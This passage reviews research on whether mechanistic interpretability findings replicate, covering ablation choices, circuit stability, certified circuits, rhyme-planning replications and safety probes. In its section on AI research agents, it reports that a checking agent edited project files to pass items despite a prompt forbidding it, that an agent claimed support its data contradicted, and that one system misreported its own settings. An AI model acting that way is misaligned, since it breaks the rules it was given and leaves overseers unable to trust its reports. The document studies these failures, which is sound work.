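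Miller and colleagues catalogued the decisions in 2024 by comparing seven earlier studies. A researcher who tests a circuit by ablation makes six choices:

| Choice | What the researcher decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | which units make up the model | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features |
| Component | what the ablation acts on | a unit's whole output (a node), one connection (an edge), or a path from input to output |
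| Value | what replaces the activation | zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | where the ablation applies | every position, or only some |
| Direction | which run to alter | corrupted values in a clean run, or clean values in a corrupted run |
| Set | which part of the model to alter | the circuit, or everything outside it |

No two of the seven studies made all six choices the same way, but some pairs differed in only one. For example, one study ablated edges and another ablated paths, but their other five choices were the same. The first study introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by ablating one edge at a time. The second examined Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 has to name a later year than the one in the prompt.

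The difference between testing a circuit by nodes and testing it by edges is easy to overlook. Suppose head A sends information to heads B and C, and the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. A node-level test leaves A's output unchanged, so both B and C receive it, while an edge-level test replaces only what C receives from A.

The result expected of a good circuit depends on whether the test ablates or restores activations, and whether it does so inside or outside the circuit. Ablating the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Restoring the circuit's heads in a corrupted run also sends their clean output along connections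 that the circuit leaves out. Ablating every excluded connection in a clean run prevents this.

The AutoCircuit library lets users compare ablation methods by ablating individual edges in TransformerLens models with zeros, means or values from another prompt. It also includes several search algorithms, and it ran ACDC much faster than the original code on a small two-layer model. Users still have to decide which ablation suits their claim.

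### From below 0% to above 100% for one circuit

Wang and colleagues recovered 87% of the logit difference with their IOI circuit under one particular combination of experimental settings. They described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by mean-ablating whole heads wherever the circuit didn't use them, taking the means over about seven prompts per template.

Miller and colleagues kept the model, the task and the circuit, and changed only the test:

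| Change to the test | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of means | lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for heads |
| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Average over more prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | higher |

Some combinations gave more than 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model did. Others gave less than 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher. The median was well over 100% for edge ablation at the positions the circuit specifies, which is the test closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. Presumably some of the excluded connections reduce that margin in the full model, so ablating them raises the percentage.

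The replacement value can change what a failing score means. Another of the circuits is for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in Pythia 2.8B. When every component was replaced with its mean value, the model got about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing. With values from another prompt, it got none right, because that prompt always named a player of a different sport and the model answered for that player. The circuit also scored 0% in this test. This doesn't refute the original study, which was meant to find where recall happens and included no claim of a full circuit.

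### Averages and single prompts

Let $F$ be the circuit's logit difference on a prompt and $M$ the full model's. There are two ways to turn many prompts into one percentage:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F]}{\mathbb{E}[M]}\times100 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{M}\times100\right].$$

With two made-up prompts, they already disagree:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
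| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Divide first, then average | | | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing. On the IOI prompts, dividing first gave substantially higher percentages, as it does here. The circuit also scores 100% in the table despite being wrong by 1 on both prompts, because the errors are in opposite directions and cancel. Miller and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in the real data, where the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

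Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that these extreme scores are less alarming than they look. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the circuit recovers 10,100% of the difference, although it is wrong by only 1. Their own measure also divides by the full model's effect, which they define as the change in its output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. On one prompt for GPT-2 small, the relative error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. Across prompts, the worst relative errors occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero, while the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the effect was large.

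They therefore call the variation between prompts "largely benign". They also suggest why small effects go with large relative errors. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, most of the increase comes from the few most important edges. When it responds weakly, the many minor edges account for a larger share of the response, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger part of it.

The argument explains the scores in the tens of thousands of percent well. It is less clear that it explains why the middle half of the scores is so widely spread, and it doesn't address whether a new set of prompts would give a different circuit.

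### When the true circuit depends on the ablation

For trained models, there is no independent ground truth for which edges belong in a circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly what the network computes.

One such program, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The head in the second layer has a direct connection from the input, but the only information it uses from this connection is each token's position. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

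- Replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because position 3 is still position 3. The circuit doesn't need the connection.
- Replacing its value with zero deletes the positions, and the output is wrong. The circuit needs the connection.

The ACDC paper treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but the three search algorithms it tested all used, or approximated, values from another prompt. None recovered that circuit completely. Miller and colleagues adapted the algorithms to work on edges and scored each one against the circuit required under its own type of ablation. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly for both X-Proportion and a program that reverses its input.

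The same ambiguity exists in IOI. Every prompt in the reference set should be completed with a name, so mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to choose between the names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit would also have to include the part that supplies it. Neither circuit is wrong, but a benchmark that scores a search algorithm by its overlap with a published circuit is only fair if the algorithm uses the same ablation that was used to find the published circuit.

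### Circuit discovery as an estimate

The Tracr example has no sampling error, since the two ablations have different correct answers. In a trained model, a team that fixes all six choices still has to pick a set of prompts, and a different set may give a different circuit. In their ICML paper *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the choice of prompts matters.

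They start from the importance score of a single edge $e$ on a single pair of prompts:

$$S(e,x,x')=Y\big(x,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, $M_e$ the activation on the edge and $Y$ the output metric, such as the logit difference. The score is exact for that pair. But a circuit is supposed to explain a task, so the relevant score is the mean over all the prompts that could belong to the task, which researchers can only estimate from a sample. A selection rule then keeps the highest-scoring edges, and a small estimation error can move an edge across the cut-off.

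Computing exact scores takes two forward passes per edge for each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million passes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs much less compute because it estimates every edge's effect from gradients. Suppose the metric is the square of one activation, $Y=a^2$, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The exact effect is $1-9=-8$. EAP multiplies the slope at the clean activation, which is 6, by the change in activation and predicts $6\times(1-3)=-12$.

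EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several steps between the two prompts. In this example the average is 4, which gives the correct −8. One version moves the input in steps and another moves the internal activations. The clean-corrupted variant takes less compute because it uses only the slopes at the two ends.

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that an edge's score varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that it is hard to identify a stable circuit from a limited sample. Averaging over more prompts helps. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is precise enough to separate strong edges from weak ones but not to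 rank edges whose scores are nearly equal.

### How 100 resamples changed the circuit

The team used the bootstrap to see how much the final circuit varies. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, so some examples appeared more than once and, on average, about 37% of the original examples were missing from each dataset. They ran the whole search on each dataset and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

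They also compared circuits from newly generated datasets and from paraphrased prompts. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (SVA), in which the verb has to match a singular or plural noun. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives the mean overlap between pairs of circuits for the eight combinations they tabulate:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
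|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| **Overall mean** | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

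The last mean excludes SVA because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. For the five combinations with all three figures, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Surprisingly, circuits found on new datasets agreed with each other much better than circuits found on bootstrap resamples, though the two methods should give roughly the same spread when the datasets are the same size. The circuits from new datasets also matched the full model better. On IOI, they gave a different answer from the full model on 15% of examples for Llama, compared with 66% for the bootstrap circuits. The two conditions probably differ in something besides the sampling, perhaps dataset size. If so, 0.561 may overstate the instability of a study with plenty of new prompts.

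Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The average in their own experiments is well below this. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement exceeds 0.8, and there nearly every configuration they tried found a circuit of a single edge.

Two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to reach the threshold of 0.8. Some circuits in this study are so small that changing one edge takes the index below 0.8. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of 6/8, or 0.75. A fixed threshold therefore favours large circuits and trivial ones, so the number of edges should appear next to the index.

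### What the lowest overlaps mean

The team then kept the data fixed and changed the search settings. For each model and task, they compared every circuit with the "median circuit". The lowest overlap for Llama Instruct on Greater-Than, 0.086, came from both combining scores by median instead of sum and patching in values from the corrupted prompt instead of means. The table shows five of the seven configurations. The number of shared edges follows from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

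| Configuration | Edges | Circuit error | Jaccard index | Edges in common with the median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, means (the median circuit) | 28 | 0.19 | 1 | 28 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, corrupted values | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
| EAP, sum, corrupted values | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, corrupted values | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, corrupted values | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |

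Some of this disagreement is only a difference in size. All 16 edges of the second circuit are also in the 28-edge median circuit, yet the index is just 0.571. The last circuit has ten edges, so its index could not exceed 10/28, or 0.36, even if the median circuit contained all of them. It contains only three, so these two circuits differ in more than size.

The almost identical errors could mean that the model has several equally good circuits, or that this measure barely responds to which edges a circuit contains. On IOI, five configurations for the same model gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges. Each circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of examples, which is too many for any of them to explain the behaviour. A null comparison, such as the error of a circuit with no edges, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

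When the team varied all the settings together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, 330 searches selected only 464 of the 32,491 edges at least once, and 94 of these appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%. The paper reports seven edges in over 80% of circuits, but its list of frequencies shows four. Either way, a few edges appeared consistently, while most of those selected appeared in only a minority of circuits.

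The strength of the corruption can also affect which circuit is found. When random noise was added to the token embeddings at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, the overlap between GPT-2 circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. A slightly different noise level may therefore give a different circuit.

### A steadier score, and circuits that follow the template

Wu and colleagues replied in June 2026 with a modified method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP). EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ equal steps and gives the gradient at every step the same weight. But the activation on an edge may hardly change during one step and jump during the next. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves:

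$$\text{EAP-IG:}\quad \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient of the metric with respect to it.

The difference can change how edges are ranked. Let $t$ go from 0 to 1 as the input changes. Edge A has activation $t^3$ and adds its square, $t^6$, to the output, while edge B has activation $t$ and adds $0.8t$. A contributes 1 in total and B contributes 0.8. With many small steps, CEAP gives exactly these scores, but EAP-IG gives A only 0.5 and ranks B first. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always orders edges correctly when their contributions simply add up, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't.

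To test CEAP, the team drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. This suggests that part of the instability comes from the scoring method and that better engineering can reduce it, but it is unclear how large that part is. Each comparison used only six pairs of circuits. Because they sampled without replacement and analysed each template separately, the results don't show whether CEAP would meet the 0.8 threshold.

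Wu and colleagues separated the templates because they believe that models use different circuits for different sentence patterns. They found one circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement (SVA) prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, circuits depended on the template in all three tasks. Since nobody can list every possible template, Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task such as indirect object identification (IOI) may be unattainable.

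This can be true even though paraphrased datasets gave an overlap of 0.799, the highest of the three, in the 2026 version of Méloux and colleagues' paper. An average over a dataset of mixed templates can be stable even if it describes none of the templates well, just as the average height of a group of adults and children can be stable without being typical of either. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of Méloux and colleagues' paper for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

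Training a model with mostly zero weights, which others have proposed to get compact circuits, didn't clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may therefore have been reusing the same few parts for unrelated purposes.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how often the words in the prompt appear in the training data, which shouldn't affect the task. Five Pythia models had to copy a word that followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very frequent, or from a control mixture. The researchers used three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions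 and extracted 75 circuits across the five models.

They used ACDC as implemented in AutoCircuit, because the original ACDC code failed on Pythia. ACDC goes through the edges one by one, replaces each activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands:

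| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The gaps are statistically reliable, so the bands seem to have their own circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and tested the result on every band. Edges that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words, but the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the band the edges came from. Random sets of the same number of edges hardly helped. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three extractions from their band.

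In the four larger models, the edges that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no reliable sign of separate mechanisms. The team calls this pattern "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed separate components for the two rules, the tests detected both the structural and the functional difference.

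In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found using rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on frequent words, but circuits found using frequent words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The team attributes this asymmetry to size, because the circuits from rarer words contain more edges. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement supports that explanation, since its circuits showed no such size difference and the asymmetry was usually reversed. The study didn't test whether circuits differ in the token positions they use.

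Testing at the node level, which keeps every output of any component in the circuit instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy here by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. For the IOI circuit, the stricter edge-level test had given the higher score. The two cases use different metrics, and a logit difference can overshoot, unlike accuracy, so it isn't safe to assume that one level of testing is always more lenient.

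Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that, at the same circuit size, EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of their larger models, whereas ACDC recovered 79–99%. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured in their bootstrap results for Llama may therefore come from a search that failed to find a working circuit.

### Certified circuits

Another remedy is to keep only the components that survive changes to the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap this idea around any existing search algorithm:

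1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the search on what remains, and repeat both steps 1,000 times.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise abstain.

Abstaining leaves the component out of the final circuit. In exchange, the method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that its decisions to include or exclude a component would stay the same after up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

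$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

A simple argument gives the same formula. Suppose someone edits $r$ examples. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the search runs on the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\ge 1.5-\tau$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula. This rules out a switch from "include" to "exclude", but by itself it doesn't rule out the share falling below $\tau$, in which case a rerun would abstain.

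With the settings that Anani and colleagues use for image models, $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the formula gives $r=1$. They report guarantees of up to 59 edits on larger datasets. At the same $\tau$, a guarantee of 59 edits requires deleting about 99% of the examples in every run, which leaves very little data for the search.

The GPT-2 small experiments used EAP-IG as the underlying search, with settings adjusted for each task. The certified circuits were as accurate as the best ordinary ones and had 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Reusing computations across the 1,000 runs kept the extra compute to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

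The guarantee is narrower than "certified" may suggest. A bootstrap resample of 100 prompts leaves out about 37 of them, which is far more than one edit, so a certified circuit could still fall below the 0.8 threshold. The guarantee also holds only for the chosen ablation, metric and search algorithm. If two heads do the same job and each appears in half the runs, the method abstains on both and may leave out something the model needs.

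### Noise, a changed question or several good explanations

Two circuits for the same model and task can differ because the sample was too small, because the experiments were designed to answer different questions, or because the model contains several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well. Statisticians call the last case non-identifiability, and even unlimited data wouldn't resolve it. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, a search that removes unnecessary heads one at a time will drop whichever it tests first. Searches that test heads in different orders can therefore find different circuits that are equally faithful and may have no head in common.

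An earlier study by Méloux and others, which both Méloux and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite, listed every valid explanation of some very small networks. Many networks had several circuits that made no errors at all, and the number grew quickly with the size of the network. In large models nobody can make such a list, but the three causes should respond differently to further tests:

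| Cause | More prompts with the same settings | Each circuit on the other's test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | overlap rises towards 1 | small differences in no consistent direction |
| A changed question | overlap stays low | each does better on its own test |
| Several good circuits | overlap stays low | both do equally well |

When teams that used different ablations disagree, the most likely cause is that they were asking different questions. This accounts for the whole disagreement in the Tracr example, and it can also explain why the IOI circuit scored 87% in one test and over 100% in another. Using different templates may also change the question, because the prompts define the task. Wu and colleagues used one prompt's circuit to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead. This is better evidence of different mechanisms than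 low overlap between circuits, but it is a single case.

The Pythia results give a rough idea of how much circuits differ when only the prompts change and the settings stay the same. In the 410M model, overlap fell short of complete by 0.554 between circuits from the same band and by 0.570 between circuits from different bands. Across the five models, the same-band shortfall was 86% to 98% of the different-band shortfall. Noise and redundancy both contribute to the same-band shortfall. The successful transfer between bands suggests that redundancy is important, but the team used one training-set size throughout, so it is unknown how far additional prompts would have raised the overlap.

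The pair of Greater-Than circuits with an overlap of 0.086 is harder to classify. The two searches patched in different values, so they measured somewhat different effects, and combining scores by their median instead of their sum favours different edges. Apart from any rounding differences, noise can't be the direct cause, because both searches used the same data. Testing each circuit with the other's ablation would show whether the two are interchangeable.

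## What replication attempts have found

A failed attempt to repeat an interpretability finding has different implications for the original depending on whether the attempt was a reproduction, a replication or a test of generalisation.

### Thirty projects checked by an AI agent

For *The Story is Not the Science*, Xiaoyan Bai and four colleagues built MechEvalAgent, which checks research by running its code as well as reading its report. It is based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team gave it 30 projects, ten of each kind:

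- replications by an AI agent, which the team told to test the claim of a known study, such as the IOI circuit;
- open-ended studies by an AI agent, on questions with no established answer, such as how a model recognises sarcasm;
- repositories by human researchers, including ROME, a method for editing facts in a model.

MechEvalAgent uses pass/fail checklists. For coherence, it checks, for example, whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the main results come with error bars or statistical tests. For reproducibility, it runs each block of code, and then a fresh session repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report. The new numbers must be within 5% of the original ones. For generalisability, it requires only one example of the finding holding on a new model and one on new data.

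More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. Human experts using the same checklists found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% for versions of the tool that couldn't run the code.

These failure rates don't describe published research, because AI agents produced two thirds of the projects. The scoring was also strict. The team ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed all three. Suppose a flawless project has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each of ten reproducibility items in each run. If the errors are independent, the chance that it fails at least one item is

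$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 45\%.$$

In practice, the three runs mostly agreed, so the effect was probably smaller. Under a majority vote, pass rates rose and agreement with the experts reached 89.4%.

Some items also have little to do with whether a result is reproducible. Under one, code fails if it repeats an earlier block without adding information, and the experts agreed with MechEvalAgent on this item only 30–40% of the time.

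The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was examined by only one of them. They also rated MechEvalAgent's explanations, giving an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, but the paper reports no check by outsiders. The count of 51 extra problems is uncertain because the averages per project in the appendix would add up to about 137.

The paper doesn't give the two headline rates separately for human repositories, but its other figures narrow them down. More than 90% of the 30 projects failed a reproducibility item, which means at least 28 did, including at least eight of the ten human repositories. All 20 agent-made projects and four human repositories failed the coherence item on statistical significance. Those 24 projects already make up the 80% headline rate for coherence failures, so no other human repository can have had one, and missing error bars or tests alone would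 be enough to produce that rate.

Human repositories passed an average of 78.9% of the items, only slightly more than the agent-made replications (75.0%) and open-ended studies (75.7%). All the generalisability failures were in human repositories, partly because their demonstration code often works with only one architecture.

### What the failures looked like

In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate a 2024 study of how GPT-2 predicts three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment three times, it found an overlapping circuit each time, but with a correlation of 0.72, about 9% higher. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent used the full dataset as instructed. The human expert noticed nothing wrong. The failure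 to reproduce the agent's number is not evidence for or against the 2024 study.

A human-written repository on removing concepts from a model lacked the code for two of its paper's analyses, one using probes and one testing resistance to attacks, so nobody could reproduce them from the repository. The paper was mainly about the removal method, though. In another human-written repository, on how models track characters' beliefs, one notebook wouldn't open because of a missing curly brace. This counts as a failure just as the missing analyses do, although someone could probably fix it in a minute.

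Running or reading the code sometimes showed that a criticism of a researcher was wrong. A human expert criticised one agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification, but the code made the switch only if the first model failed to load. The experts also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, in a study of multilingual instructions, an agent reported an effect of +0.13 for one neuron as if it covered the whole task, when it came from translation alone.

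### AI agents as replicators

When the agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit, the circuit it found recovered −4.2% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit. The agent's circuit preferred the wrong name on average, yet the agent concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai's team suspects that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data instead of drawing one from its own result. Famous circuits are therefore a poor test of whether an agent can replicate research, since it may already know the expected answer. *Mechanist* reduces this problem by using recent papers, as long as they appeared after the agent's training data ends.

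*Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a system for autonomous research, reports a failed replication of work on sparse autoencoders. The full run had seven variants with five replicates each. Some replicates were byte-for-byte identical on nine metrics, although training runs with different seeds should differ. The system wrote in its paper that there were 16,384 features, but the run's record listed 1,024, and 81.6% of the features were inactive. The explained variance was negative, so the autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately than if it had always output the average activation.

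The system's internal reviewers gave the writing 8 out of 10, while the scores for the research fell to 4.5 and 5. An earlier stage had shown that the main metric was broken, because it returned exactly zero for 26 of 27 GPT-2 checkpoints. The system should have fixed the metric before running anything larger. This attempt is no evidence against the original finding, because the system never ran a working version of the experiment.

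Agents that check research have related weaknesses. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though its prompt forbade edits. The team restricted its access to the files, but found that it still tended to avoid negative verdicts on ambiguous items. Anyone who relies on such an agent needs to check its notebook as well as its verdict.

### Rhyme planning in smaller models

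In 2025, Lindsey and others at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model can end the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline before the second line. Suppressing them and injecting a feature for "green" changed the line's last word, but only when done at that newline. Across 25 poems, injecting a planned-word feature made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

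Neither the model nor its transcoder is public, so outsiders can't reproduce or replicate this result in full. They can only test whether it generalises, which is what Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, attempted with four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin used public cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, and tested three claims in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme:

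| Claim | Result on the open models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | held in all seven combinations |
| That position is the newline before the line | not recovered: it was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh |
| Features for the coming rhyme are active at the newline | not recovered: they were no more common there than in the middle of a line |

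Even the result in the first row is only a limited success. Random features also had their largest effect at the last token, because the model predicts the next word from there. The rhyme features had a much larger effect than random ones in two combinations, where the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. In the other five combinations, its probability stayed below 0.01.

The prompts in these tests stopped just before the rhyming word, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also stopped the prompt at the newline, intervened there and let the model write the whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention didn't redirect the rhyme at the end.

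Jacopin may also have chosen the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a particular completion, but Jacopin had no software that could do this for the public transcoders on a consumer GPU. Jacopin instead chose features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in some other form.

Activation patching avoids this problem because it needs no features. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and copied the newline's residual stream from one into the other at every layer. Gemma switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could be chance. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. This result is the study's strongest evidence that the newline carries no plan, but it covers only one model. That model rhymed in just 20–42% of lines on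 this kind of prompt, so it may have had little to plan.

Jacopin describes the last two claims as "not recovered" rather than refuted, which seems right. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than these models. Hanna and Ameisen, whom Jacopin cites, found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges as models get larger.

The comparison was also harder because Lindsey and colleagues didn't report how strong their intervention was, and the best strength in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, replacing a single injected feature raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline, though the word's probability reached only 0.009. Two teams could have reported opposite results if they picked different features, or if one reported the ratio and the other the probability.

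The same study contains a successful replication. Maar and others had changed how often models rhyme by adding a steering vector, the difference between two average activations. Jacopin followed their protocol on Llama 3.2 3B, and the rhyme rate fell from 60% to 30%, in line with their main result. The test was small, with only six outcomes changing. On Gemma 2 2B, a steering vector made in the same way raised the rate by 20 percentage points. Gemma's vector was about ten times as long, but the effects were still opposite after Jacopin adjusted for length.

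### Safety probes on other models and other prompts

Companies can use probes to flag harmful requests, so it matters whether the probes work beyond the model and data in the original study. Khatri mentions an earlier study with Chan (2026), which reproduced safety probes across several model families and found that batch size hardly affected prompt activations. The study is partly a test of generalisation because it covers several families.

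The original was probably *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which trained probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and didn't test other models. The probes' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. If so, Khatri worked on both studies, so Khatri and Chan's work isn't an independent check.

Khatri also ran an exact reproduction of the later study on numerical noise. Retraining all 864 probes on the same stored activations gave identical accuracy and F1 scores in all 7,776 tests. This rules out hidden randomness in the training code, but it can show little else because the activations, seed and researcher were the same.

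A probe that scores well on a benchmark may do poorly on other prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) re-examined probes for malicious prompts on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, and found that the probes did poorly on data unlike their training set in all three model families. Harmful prompts and cleaned versions of them had similar activations despite their different meanings, which suggests that the probes had learned surface patterns. The same models classified prompts very accurately when asked directly. *Safety Beyond the Interface* concludes from its scores that information about safety is already organised in the model's activations, but a probe that relies on wording could also score well on a familiar benchmark.

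A trend across many probes may generalise more easily than any single probe. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The lowest error that a model's probes could reach fell as a power law in model size in every family and on every task, though the constants differed. Laws fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A team can therefore estimate how well a new probe should perform, but still has to train one for each model.

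Some replication attempts stall because nobody recorded the original procedure. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses a published notebook that formats prompts in two ways, with no record of which one produced the published numbers. The paper reports results for both. During the same project, corrupted line endings changed another result, so the code now checks that prompts match byte for byte before comparing two conditions.

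### The same attention heads in other seeds and sizes

Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint. They cite 2024 work by Tigges and others, in which the general mechanisms stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training, but the specific neurons were less consistent.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. Comparing head numbers can't answer this, even for models of the same architecture, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott lists five ways two components could correspond: by their function, when they form in training, their position, how they interact with other components, and their location in the space of possible weights.

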